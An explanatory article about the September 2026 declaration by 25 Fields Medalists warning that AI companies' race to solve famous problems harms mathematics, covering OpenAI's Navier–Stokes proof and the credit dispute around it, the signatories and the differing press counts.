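# Who signed and organized the Fields Medalists' declaration on AI of September 2026

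## What the declaration says and what prompted it

"A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" is a declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. It was posted on Friday 11 September 2026 on the website Math and AI (mathandai.org), where other people could then add their signatures. The medalists say that AI companies are harming mathematics by racing to solve its famous problems. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the 25, reproduced the text and the names the same day in a blog post with the same title. He writes there that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the medalists.

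### The Fields Medal

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the world body of national mathematical organizations, awards the Fields Medal every four years at its congress. According to the IMU's *Fields Medal* page, a committee chooses at least two winners, with a strong preference for four, and a winner's 40th birthday must not fall before 1 January of the congress year. The prize is 15,000 Canadian dollars, according to *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians* (Duong and Sumner, 2026). The IMU announced the 2026 winners in Philadelphia on 23 July, seven weeks before the declaration.

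Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Fields Medal* describes the medal as the closest equivalent. That explains much of the press attention. Joseph Howlett's Scientific American report on the declaration used the same comparison in its title, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The number of names also matters, because at four medals a congress, the IMU takes about 25 years to produce 25 winners. The medal is evidence only of mathematical achievement, not of knowledge of the AI industry. But most of the declaration concerns what mathematics is for and how people come to understand it, which the winners can speak about from experience.

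### The Navier–Stokes announcement

AI companies had been using mathematics to showcase their models. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a result that many mathematicians consider the first major AI-generated breakthrough, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each problem since 2000.

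The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and which engineers and forecasters use for aircraft and weather. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, under these equations, reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a "blowup". Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* compares it to water circling a bathtub drain and spinning faster as it nears the center, except that in a blowup the spin at one point would become infinitely fast. No real fluid can do that, so the equations would stop describing fluids where a blowup occurs.

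*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) proves that blowup can happen. The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth outside force. A vortex forms, narrows and stretches, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents (programs that work largely on their own and exchange messages), which reached the proof after about 88 hours. Another 17 hours went into a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The official problem statement allows an outside force, so the proof settles the problem. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also made heavy use of AI to prove blowup with no outside force (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann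 Hypothesis*).

Buckmaster and Alpöge were also in a dispute with OpenAI over credit, which broke out the night before the company's announcement. Just before midnight on 7 September, they released proofs of blowup for three simpler sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They had used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they published earlier than they wanted to because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. According to Live Science, Buckmaster complains that OpenAI then took up the approach through a smooth outside force, which almost nobody else was following. Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says the company did not answer when asked whether it had trained its model on them. Buckmaster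 also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge off the list of authors, and that a threat to go public met with the reply "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster did not allege theft, saying, "I do not know whether our data was used."

OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted it to start its effort on 1 September, and that it later realized the rumor was about these two. It recognizes their priority on their version of the Euler result and says it offered them a joint announcement. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but its position hardened within a day. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding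 Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that by the evening of 9 September the company was telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Buckmaster dates the decisive Euler result to 15 August, so that denial, if accurate, covers the most important work.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* observed that the two Navier–Stokes efforts used similar methods. OpenAI's Euler proof took a quite different approach. The similar methods are weaker evidence of copying because both Navier–Stokes efforts built on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published. OpenAI's paper cites their work, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. None of this establishes how the agents came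 to the method.

Not every mathematical body reacted with alarm. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), dated 10 September, calls the solution a milestone and joins in "admiration and celebration", though the society also considers it a major problem that outsiders cannot use the model. The medalists' declaration followed a day later and does not mention OpenAI, Navier–Stokes or Buckmaster. Its connection to them is inferred from the timing, the medalists' stated sense of urgency, and reports such as Howlett's, which presents the declaration as the close of perhaps the most consequential week in the history of mathematics.

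The declaration's central idea predates the announcement by a few days. On 3 September, Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem, then still open, as an example in a Mastodon thread about how AI solutions could hold a field back. On 7 September, hours before OpenAI published, Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, welcomed Buckmaster and Alpöge's results but described solving such problems as "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding, which is nearly the wording used in the declaration.

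### The argument

The medalists open the nine-paragraph declaration by granting that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. But they object to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks, tasks for measuring and comparing models. They consider this bad for mathematics and for the people who do it. The title uses a term from AI research, where a system is called misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. The medalists apply the word to the difference between the companies' goals and their own.

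Their argument starts with the past role of famous problems, which were "landmarks and lighthouses" by which mathematicians could judge how well they understood a subject. A solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then analyze the solution in talks and discussions and simplify it until, in the best case, it appeared in a textbook that a graduate student or even an undergraduate could follow.

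From this the medalists conclude that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, which is conceptual understanding. A proxy works as long as it tracks what it stands for, but AI can produce a correct proof from which no person has yet learned anything. If companies collect proofs for their own sake, the number of solved problems rises but no longer indicates how much mathematicians understand. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) takes this passage to be the declaration's main argument. He declined to sign perhaps mainly because many mathematicians, himself included, care more about solving problems than the passage allows.

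The medalists also make a stronger claim, that chasing the proxy can damage the goal. Ever faster mass production of "true/false" statements, they write, "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas." They give no example, but Tao gave one in his thread of 3 September. Engineers and forecasters already compute fluid flows well enough without knowing whether blowup is possible, so an answer would not transform weather prediction. The value of the Navier–Stokes problem lay in what people would learn while solving it. Tao feared a mostly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Open problems also attract people to a subject. Tao described them to the New York Times as "great focus points", in a remark quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. A problem presumably attracts far less interest once it is solved.

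This part of the argument is a forecast, and the results since then are mixed. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu followed up with a proof of blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force, written for people to read. The same month, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. That proof is enormous and exists only as Lean code. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to extract the ideas from it, but thinks it helps that there is at least a human author to ask. A proof that a computer has checked and nobody has digested is very close to what the medalists had in mind. No one can know yet whether such a proof leaves the ground barren or just takes people a long time to read.

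The medalists also write that AI solutions often come out in a rush, with no time for a proper writeup, for isolating the new methods or for citing earlier work, and that this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. The people who rushed the week before included the two mathematicians with the grievance. Buckmaster apologized for one of the pair's three papers, which, in words quoted by Quanta Magazine, "can only be described as AI slop". They had planned a more elegant version. In another Mastodon post, quoted by Live Science, Tao warned of a consequence that is not in the declaration. If the mere rumor of progress can set thousands of agents to work on a problem, mathematicians have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas with each other.

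Both worries rest on a view of mathematics as something people hand on to each other. The medalists call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources. An adviser often suggests a problem to build a student's skills, and a shortcut to the answer defeats that purpose. Ideas spread through talks, private conversations and careful writing, all of which take time. An idea from an AI system also needs mathematicians willing to spread it in these ways. Without them, the medalists argue, it would never become "fully alive" and the chain from one mathematician to the next would break.

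The medalists then extend their argument beyond mathematics. They argue that in many occupations, years of training yield both a product and a person who understands it and can ask new questions. AI systems, building on earlier human work, increasingly deliver the product without training such a person. The medalists expect other scientific and creative professions, and possibly all of humanity, to face the same change. This is the declaration's broadest and least developed claim, as it names no other profession and gives no examples.

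Though the declaration is severe, the medalists accept that AI could enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study and understanding" and that their profession will have to adapt. They do not call for keeping AI out of mathematics. They think that whether the changes are helpful or destructive depends largely on the people who control the technology, but they do not specify what those people should do. They do not propose a moratorium, a standard for crediting earlier work, or conditions for announcing a result, and they do not request access to unreleased models. The declaration ends with an appeal to mathematicians, AI companies and society at large to address the issues urgently.

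The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a group of mathematicians and other scholars had published on 2 June with the IMU's endorsement, contains more specific measures than the medalists' declaration. According to a summary by the University of Edinburgh, it sets out what individual mathematicians, organizations and governments can do, and asks that commercial users of AI meet the standards of academic research. The medalists' text is a statement of alarm by comparison, probably in part because it was prepared in a hurry. Tao regretted that there had been no time for the kind of consultation that went into the Leiden Declaration.

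## The 25 names on the published list

Tao's copy of the declaration lists 25 names below the text, in alphabetical order by surname, each with only a medal year. Some press reports gave the number as 24. Tao edited the post at least twice in the two days after publishing it, but the version from about an hour after publication has the same names as the version of 13 September.

The medalists signed without affiliations, so their signatures do not commit any university or institute. This table adds fields and institutions to Tao's list as background. The field descriptions are simplified from the IMU's citations and a poster by MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' archive on the history of mathematics.

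| Initial signatory | Medal | Field of work | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artur Avila | 2014 | Systems that change over time | University of Zurich; IMPA, Rio de Janeiro |
| Manjul Bhargava | 2014 | Number theory | Princeton University |
| Caucher Birkar | 2018 | Shapes defined by polynomial equations | Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| Pierre Deligne | 1978 | Algebraic geometry and number theory | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
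| Yu Deng | 2026 | Equations for gases and waves | University of Chicago |
| Simon Donaldson | 1986 | Four-dimensional spaces | Imperial College London; Stony Brook University |
| Hugo Duminil-Copin | 2022 | Phase transitions, such as magnetization | Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), near Paris; University of Geneva |
| Alessio Figalli | 2018 | Cheapest ways to move material | ETH Zurich |
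| Martin Hairer | 2014 | Equations with random noise | EPFL, Lausanne; Imperial College London |
| June Huh | 2022 | Counting problems solved with geometry | Princeton University |
| Maxim Kontsevich | 1998 | Geometry connected with physics | IHES |
| Elon Lindenstrauss | 2010 | Long-run behavior of moving systems | Hebrew University of Jerusalem |
| Pierre-Louis Lions | 1994 | Partial differential equations | Collège de France, Paris |
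| James Maynard | 2022 | Prime numbers | University of Oxford |
| Curt McMullen | 1998 | Repeated functions and geometry | Harvard University |
| Shigefumi Mori | 1990 | Classifying three-dimensional algebraic shapes | Kyoto University |
| Ngô Bảo Châu | 2010 | Symmetry in number theory | University of Chicago |
| Andrei Okounkov | 2006 | Probability, symmetry and geometry | Columbia University; University of California, Berkeley |
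| Peter Scholze | 2018 | Geometry of whole-number equations | Max Planck Institute for Mathematics and University of Bonn |
| Stanislav Smirnov | 2010 | Random processes in physics | University of Geneva |
| Terence Tao | 2006 | Differential equations, prime numbers | University of California, Los Angeles |
| Maryna Viazovska | 2022 | Densest packings of spheres | EPFL, Lausanne |
| Cédric Villani | 2010 | Gases and plasmas | University of Lyon |
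| Wendelin Werner | 2006 | Random curves in the plane | University of Cambridge |
| Efim Zelmanov | 1994 | Algebra | Southern University of Science and Technology, Shenzhen |

Some of these institutions are less certain than others for September 2026. The University of Chicago (2026) described Deng as a mathematics professor there on 30 July. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, from the IMA, a British professional society, confirms that Scholze is a director of the Max Planck Institute. Most of the rest come from general lists of medalists, which can be years out of date. Some lists still have Werner in Zurich and Zelmanov in San Diego, and the entries for Lindenstrauss and Ngô may also be outdated.

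### What they won the medal for

Six of the 25 (Deng, Figalli, Hairer, Lions, Tao and Villani) won at least partly for work on partial differential equations, which include the Navier–Stokes equations. Some of this work is close to the physics of fluids. Deng, for example, derived the Boltzmann equation, which describes a thin gas, from the motion of colliding hard spheres, according to the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026*.

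The other 19 are known for their work in number theory, geometry, algebra or probability. This makes it hard to dismiss the declaration as a complaint from the one field whose best-known problem OpenAI had just solved.

About half of the signers won their medals for the sort of achievement that the declaration calls a proxy. Viazovska proved that a particular arrangement of equal spheres in eight dimensions is the densest possible. Zelmanov solved the restricted Burnside problem, a question about when certain algebraic systems must be finite. Deligne completed the proof of the Weil conjectures, one of which is a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. The citation or prize lecture also names a particular problem, conjecture or proof for Birkar, Duminil-Copin, Huh, Kontsevich, McMullen, Mori, Ngô, Smirnov and Villani, for a total of 12. Others won mainly for methods or theories. The IMU honored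 Hairer for creating a theory of equations disturbed by random noise, and Scholze for transforming a branch of geometry.

These careers are in some tension with the claim that solving problems is only a tool. But the IMU often praised the method along with the solution. It honored Ngô for proving the Fundamental Lemma by introducing new methods from algebraic geometry, which fits the medalists' account of what solutions used to bring.

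A few signers also have experience in AI policy. Villani, for example, sat in the French parliament from 2017 to 2022 and led the work on a 2018 report to the French government about national AI strategy.

### Tao, Huh and Mori

Tao, who grew up in Australia, won in 2006 for work ranging from partial differential equations to patterns in the prime numbers. He served on US President Joe Biden's council of science advisers and co-led its working group on generative AI. He is probably the signer best known outside mathematics, partly because of his blog.

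June Huh won in 2022 for applying ideas from geometry to combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement. He had dropped out of high school hoping to become a poet. As an undergraduate in Seoul, he met the Japanese mathematician Heisuke Hironaka, a 1970 medalist, who encouraged him to go to graduate school in mathematics.

Mori won the Fields Medal in 1990 for work on classifying three-dimensional shapes defined by polynomial equations. Birkar later extended the research program that grew out of it. Mori was president of the IMU from 2015 to 2018, the first from Asia, and held the office when the IMU gave medals to Birkar, Figalli and Scholze. He signed the declaration as a medalist, almost eight years after his term ended, so his signature does not give it the IMU endorsement that the Leiden Declaration has.

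### The share of living medalists

By medal year, the list has one signer each from 1978, 1986 and 1990, two each from 1994 and 1998, three from 2006, four from 2010, three each from 2014 and 2018, four from 2022 and one from 2026:

1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 25

Turning this into a share requires the number of medalists who were alive on 11 September 2026. EMS Press' *Fields Medalists and IMU Award Winners* lists 60 Fields medalists up to 2018. Four more people won in 2022 and four in 2026, for a total of 68, living and dead. The total includes Grigori Perelman, who declined the medal in 2006 but is still listed as a winner.

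Of the 68, 21 had died. An older count of the living could easily be wrong, because Sergei Novikov died in 2024 and Heisuke Hironaka in March 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Heisuke Hironaka, Groundbreaking Mathematician, Is Dead at 94*, New York Times). Two much younger winners had also died, Maryam Mirzakhani at 40 (Segarra, 2017, *Maryam Mirzakhani, First Woman to Earn the Math Equivalent of the Nobel*) and Vaughan Jones at 67 (IMPA, *Vaughan Jones, Fields Medal winner in 1990, dies*).

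| Medal year | Winners | Deceased, with year of death | Living | Signed | Living but absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 2 | Ahlfors (1996), Douglas (1965) | 0 | 0 | |
| 1950 | 2 | Schwartz (2002), Selberg (2007) | 0 | 0 | |
| 1954 | 2 | Kodaira (1997) | 1 | 0 | Jean-Pierre Serre |
| 1958 | 2 | Roth (2015), Thom (2002) | 0 | 0 | |
| 1962 | 2 | Hörmander (2012) | 1 | 0 | John Milnor |
| 1966 | 4 | Atiyah (2019), Cohen (2007), Grothendieck (2014) | 1 | 0 | Stephen Smale |
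| 1970 | 4 | Baker (2018), Hironaka (2026), Novikov (2024) | 1 | 0 | John Thompson |
| 1974 | 2 | | 2 | 0 | Enrico Bombieri, David Mumford |
| 1978 | 4 | Quillen (2011) | 3 | 1 | Charles Fefferman, Grigory Margulis |
| 1982 | 3 | Thurston (2012) | 2 | 0 | Alain Connes, Shing-Tung Yau |
| 1986 | 3 | | 3 | 1 | Gerd Faltings, Michael Freedman |
| 1990 | 4 | Jones (2020) | 3 | 1 | Vladimir Drinfeld, Edward Witten |
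| 1994 | 4 | Bourgain (2018), Yoccoz (2016) | 2 | 2 | |
| 1998 | 4 | | 4 | 2 | Richard Borcherds, Timothy Gowers |
| 2002 | 2 | Voevodsky (2017) | 1 | 0 | Laurent Lafforgue |
| 2006 | 4 | | 4 | 3 | Grigori Perelman |
| 2010 | 4 | | 4 | 4 | |
| 2014 | 4 | Mirzakhani (2017) | 3 | 3 | |
| 2018 | 4 | | 4 | 3 | Akshay Venkatesh |
| 2022 | 4 | | 4 | 4 | |
| 2026 | 4 | | 4 | 1 | John Pardon, Jacob Tsimerman, Hong Wang |
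| **Total** | **68** | **21** | **47** | **25** | **22** |

(The medals of Connes, Thurston and Yau stand under 1983 at EMS Press, because martial law in Poland delayed that congress by a year. The IMU had announced the winners in 1982.)

The calculation is then:

68 − 21 = 47 living medalists

25 ÷ 47 = 0.532, or about 53 percent

A narrow majority of the 47 living medalists signed. A majority requires 24, so even the lower number in some press reports would have been enough. If Perelman is excluded because he never accepted the medal, the share is 25 of 46, or about 54 percent.

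The number of living medalists is the less certain part of this share, since several are very old. Serre turned 100 four days after the declaration, and Smale was 96, Milnor 95 and Thompson 93. But one overlooked death among those not on the list would raise the share by only about a percentage point.

Every living medalist from 1994, 2010, 2014 and 2022 signed. The same would be true of 2006 if one left out Perelman.

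Support varied widely by generation. Of the 19 living winners from 2006 to 2022, 17 signed (89 percent), compared with seven of the 24 living winners from 2002 and earlier (29 percent). Deng was the only 2026 winner to sign. Younger medalists may feel the change more because they are in the middle of their careers and have more students to worry about, though that doesn't fit the 2026 winners. The pattern could also reflect who was in touch with whom that week.

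### The 22 who are absent

Nobody who won the medal before 1978 signed. Six of the absent medalists are from those years, and all were at least 85 years old: Serre, Milnor, Smale, Thompson, Bombieri and Mumford. Three winners from 2026 are also absent. Duong and Sumner place Pardon at Stony Brook University, Tsimerman at the University of Toronto, and Wang at New York University and IHES. Wang and Viazovska are the only living women with the medal, and only Viazovska signed.

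Several medalists missing from the list have close connections to the problems at issue. Fefferman wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI set out to satisfy. Smale included the same problem in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the 21st century. Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium Prize Problem to be solved, and turned down both the million-dollar prize and the Fields Medal. The absence of their names does not show what they thought of the declaration.

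Gowers disagreed with part of the text, but that does not mean he approves of what the AI companies are doing. Without a public explanation like his, readers cannot tell a medalist who refused from one who never saw the message, was ill, dislikes joint statements or wanted more time. The medalists had about a week, and anyone who missed the release could still sign later on Math and AI. The 53 percent figure covers only the initial signatories.

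The signatures are good evidence that 25 people accepted the text, but poor evidence of how strongly each one agrees with it. A person may sign a nine-paragraph declaration because of one paragraph and put up with the rest, particularly when there is little time to negotiate the wording. Authorship cannot be inferred from the list either. Avila comes first because the order is alphabetical, and Tao's role in publicizing the text does not make him its author.

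The 25 signatures are also not independent judgments. Tao describes discussions among the medalists, and some of them have known each other for a long time. Duminil-Copin, for example, wrote his doctorate under Smirnov. People in such a group influence each other, and signing is easier once respected colleagues have signed. Their agreement can still be sincere, but it is weaker evidence than the same answer from 25 people who had never discussed the question.

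### Links to AI companies

The list includes no statements of interests, so readers cannot tell from it whether a signer has advised, worked with or taken money from an AI company.

In late May 2026, about three and a half months before the Fields Medalists' declaration, OpenAI posted a video on social media in which Tao spoke highly of its products' potential to support research. *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), an AFP article about the Leiden Declaration carried by The Star, reported on the video. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, told AFP that the main AI companies were using mathematics to attract investment in a "competition to the death". Harris also called Tao "a very generous person" who gives an enormous amount to mathematics, but was uneasy about the attention on him.

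Appearing in OpenAI's video did not make Tao an employee, and it does not establish that the company paid him. If anything, it makes his signature more informative, because someone who had publicly praised OpenAI's tools in May is unlikely to have signed in September out of a general dislike of AI. Signing was also consistent with that praise, since the declaration does not reject such tools.

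## Why some reports said 24 and others 25

The declaration had 25 initial signatories, and news outlets in Paraguay, China, Russia, South Korea and the United States all reported that number. *Appello delle medaglie Fields* (Maddmaths!, 2026), a page on an Italian mathematics website, gives both 24 and 25. No other report of 24 has come to light in English, French, Italian, Japanese, Korean or Russian, so the discrepancy may just be one person's slip.

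### The count in the first days

Tao published his blog post, which mentions "25 initial signatories", at 17:27 UTC on 11 September. Thirteen minutes later, in a Mastodon post (2026), he wrote of "a group of 25 Fields Medalists, including myself" and linked to an article about the declaration in The Economist. The magazine's reporter probably knew about the declaration in advance, since the article was online almost as soon as Tao's blog post.

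The Spanish agency EFE gave the earliest known count by a news organization about four hours later, in *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (ABC Color, 2026). EFE spelled the number out as "Veinticinco" (twenty-five), so a mistyped digit is unlikely.

Chinese and Russian media followed overnight. The Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin gave the number of medalists as 25 in *Breaking! Joint Statement by 25 Fields Medalists Including Terence Tao and Yu Deng* (2026), as did the business outlet Yicai in *25 Fields Medalists Issue Joint Warning* (2026). In Russia, the state television site Vesti.ru published Alexei Karpenko's *World's Leading Mathematicians See a Threat in the Rapid Development of AI* (2026), and the state news agency RIA Novosti published *World's Leading Mathematicians Write Open Letter on the Danger of AI* (2026) less than half an hour later.

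Many of these counts are not independent. In South Korea, Hong Ji-hee (2026) of iNews24 and Ko Il-hwan (2026) of the Segye Ilbo credited the French agency AFP, and their articles share an opening sentence and most of a headline, *AI Math Solving "Threatens Human Intellectual Activity"*. *Mathematicians on the Harm of AI to Science* (KazanFirst, 2026), published by a regional Russian site, took its number from RIA Novosti. All of these reports may depend on the number the medalists published. The list itself is better evidence for 25, because anyone can count the names.

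| Time (UTC) | Report | Number of medalists |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September, 17:27 | Tao's blog post | 25 |
| 11 September, 17:40 | Tao's Mastodon post | 25 |
| 11 September, 21:45 | ABC Color, from EFE | 25 |
| 11 September, 23:03 | Jiqizhixin, reposted on Sina | 25 |
| 12 September, 02:45 | Yicai | 25 |
| 12 September, 05:15 | Karpenko | 25 |
| 12 September, 05:39 | RIA Novosti | 25 |
| 12 September, 06:41 | Hong, from AFP | 25 |
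| 12 September, 06:50 | Ko, from AFP | 25 |
| 12 September, 12:36 | KazanFirst, from RIA Novosti | 25 |
| 12 September, hour unknown | Maddmaths! | 24 and 25 |
| 14 September | Howlett | 25 |

### Possible causes of the 24

Maddmaths!, which several Italian mathematical societies support, published an Italian translation of the declaration on a page that has both numbers in its metadata. The description that search engines can show under a link reads "24 medaglie Fields hanno pubblicato una lettera aperta" ("24 Fields medals have published an open letter"). The preview text that social networks can show when somebody shares the page has the same sentence with 25.

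The preview text ends in an ellipsis, like an automatic excerpt from an article. It also has the curly apostrophes that WordPress, the site's software, normally puts into published text, while the search description has the straight ones typed on a keyboard. Somebody probably typed 24, later corrected the article and forgot to update the description. That would explain why both numbers still appear, but not where the 24 came from.

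The difference may come from a late signature. If 24 medalists had agreed when advance copies went out, and another joined just before the release, someone with an advance copy could have written 24. The Economist published quickly, so such copies plausibly existed. But Tao was already writing 25 on Friday evening, Italian time, and the Italian page is from Saturday, so its editors would have had to use an outdated copy. No list with 24 names has surfaced. The list is very unlikely to have changed after the release, since the names in Tao's post stayed the same.

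The 24 could also have come from a phrase like "Tao and 24 others". Tao's words "including myself" could easily have led an English-speaking journalist to write it that way, and a hurried reader could then have taken 24 for the total. Korean and Chinese journalists were less likely to cause this mistake, because the usual phrase in both languages names one or two people and then gives a total that includes them. The Italian sentence doesn't mention Tao or anyone else, though, so it contains no trace of such a phrase.

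Someone may also have miscounted, since Tao's list doesn't number the names, or mistyped, since 4 and 5 are next to each other on a keyboard. This is the most probable of the three explanations because it doesn't depend on an advance copy or a lost phrase, but no document confirms it. The cause remains unknown, though an earlier saved version of the page or a statement from its editors might settle it.

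### Whose names came first

In the alphabetical list, Avila is first, Deng fifth, Huh tenth and Tao 21st. Journalists named one or two people in the headline or opening sentence, often ones their readers would know.

Korean reports led with Huh, who grew up in South Korea. The business daily Edaily began its headline with Huh's name (*June Huh and Other Fields Medalists: "Race to Solve Hard Problems With AI Damages the Essence of Mathematics"*, 2026). Ko named Huh and then Tao. Hong wrote an almost identical sentence but named only Huh.

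Chinese reports put Tao first and Deng, who comes from China, second. Yicai added Scholze as a third name.

A French summary, *L'IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens* (Le Fil IA, 2026), identified five signers as French: Avila, Duminil-Copin, Lions, Villani and Werner. AI agents write the site's summaries, and no person reads them before publication.

National pride doesn't explain every choice. RIA Novosti and Karpenko opened with the number 25 and no names, although four signers (Kontsevich, Okounkov, Smirnov and Zelmanov) come from Russia. In the United States, Howlett singled out Tao because he had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had recently become more worried. Mori would have been the obvious choice for Japanese newspapers, but no Japanese report has come to light.

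### How the wording changed in retelling

Tao described the 25 as initial signatories of a text that came out of their discussions, and Yicai described them the same way. Heng Yu of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI went further in *What Exactly Are Fields Medalists Terence Tao and Yu Deng Against?* (2026), writing that the 25 had jointly initiated the statement and were its first signers. A small English-language newsletter retold QbitAI's story as *Fields Medalists Warn AI Companies' 'Brute Force' Math Threatens Academic Research* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), which describes the 25 as "led by Terry Tao and Deng Yu". Nothing in Tao's post supports that. The newsletter probably called Deng a leader because Chinese journalists, whose readers knew his name, had listed him second.

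By 18 September, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts had stated in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the 25 signatories "co-authored" the declaration, but their signatures alone don't show that they helped write it.

One Korean report appears to have replaced "initial" with "at least." In *AI That Uses Math as a Benchmark Is a Serious Problem* (2026), Jeong Jong-o of iNews24 quoted Tao in Korean as announcing a list of "at least 25" medalists. The Korean words for "initial" (*choecho*) and "at least" (*choeso*) differ by a single consonant, so this looks like a typing error or a misreading. Elsewhere in the article, Jeong gives the number as 25, but a reader who saw only the quotation could conclude that nobody knew the exact number.

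Howlett used "first signatories" more loosely, applying it to Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who does not have a Fields Medal and is not one of the 25 initial signatories. The description would fit if she was one of the first people to sign on the website after the release. Howlett's own count of medalists is 25.

Some reports changed what the 25 appeared to have signed. RIA Novosti's opening sentence attributed the harm to artificial intelligence itself rather than to the companies' use of problems as benchmarks. KazanFirst copied that sentence but then quoted the medalists' complaint about the companies. In the second half of its headline, Jiqizhixin turned the medalists' warning about "fertile ground" into a flat claim that AI companies are destroying mathematics. AsiaAI.FYI put "brute force" in quotation marks in its headline, but the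 phrase comes from the headline of Heng's article, not the declaration.

Le Fil IA called the declaration a denunciation of OpenAI's practices, although the medalists did not name the company. The Economist seems to have also linked it to OpenAI on the first day, since the web address in Tao's Mastodon post contains the words "top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods". The timing makes this reading reasonable, but a medalist could sign the text without taking a position on OpenAI's dispute with Buckmaster.

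The largest addition is in Jeong's article. Park Han-woo, a dean at Yeungnam University in South Korea, told Jeong that the statement stresses open disclosure of automated tools and makes human authors responsible for correct results and complete citations. The declaration contains no such rules. Park then discussed the more specific Leiden Declaration and may have confused the two texts.

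## How the declaration was organized and what Math and AI is

The medalists have said little in public about how they produced the declaration. The fullest account is the opening of Tao's blog post, where he writes that the text "grew out of discussions between ourselves over the last week". It is not publicly known who started the discussions, whether they took place by email or on calls, or how many medalists were invited.

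### A week of discussion

"The last week" is ambiguous. If Tao meant the seven days before Friday 11 September, the discussions began around 4 September, the day after his Mastodon thread about AI solutions that could hold a field back and four days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. The medalists would then have already been discussing the general trend when OpenAI's announcement gave them a reason to hurry. If he meant the working week, the discussions began on Monday 7 September at the earliest, and 25 people agreed on nine paragraphs in less than five days. The text fits either reading, because the medalists write about progress "over the last few months" and mention no single event.

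The medalists did not consult more widely. Tao calls this unfortunate, but says they decided that they "needed to release a statement sooner rather than later". He doesn't say why they couldn't wait a few more weeks. They may have wanted to publish while the press was still paying attention to mathematics. They may also have expected more announcements like OpenAI's, and one did follow on 21 September, when the company reported that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

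### The release

On 11 September the declaration appeared in English on Math and AI and on Tao's blog, and in French as an opinion piece in Le Monde. Le Monde's headline was about goals that "divergent profondément" (diverge profoundly), which is a fair translation of "severely misaligned" but loses the English title's allusion to AI research. The Economist published its article about the declaration the same day, and Tao's post also links to a short video interview with James Maynard, another of the 25.

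The medalists worked fast, but the release took some planning. A national newspaper's editor had to agree to run the opinion piece, it had to be translated, and the website had to be ready to accept signatures.

No published source identifies who drafted the declaration. Tao calls it "our declaration", and Hairer (2026) introduces its last paragraph with "we conclude by saying" in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, a post about an advisory group that formed soon afterwards. Any signer of a joint text might write this way, even one who had not helped draft it.

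The passage about proxies is so close to Tao's blog post of 7 September that he probably influenced it, but a colleague who had read the post could have written it. In another passage, mathematical ideas "pursue their journey even further", which sounds like a translation from French. Several of the 25 are French speakers, and many others work in a second language, so this is far too little evidence to identify anyone.

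### A website, not an organization

"Math and AI" is the name in the web address mathandai.org. On Mastodon, Tao announced "a joint declaration on Math and AI", directly followed by the address, so there the phrase gives the declaration's subject. On his blog, he calls the site "this web page" and says "we" posted the text there. Hairer, Howlett and the blog Proofs and Prompts all link to the site for the text of the declaration. None of them mentions a body called Math and AI.

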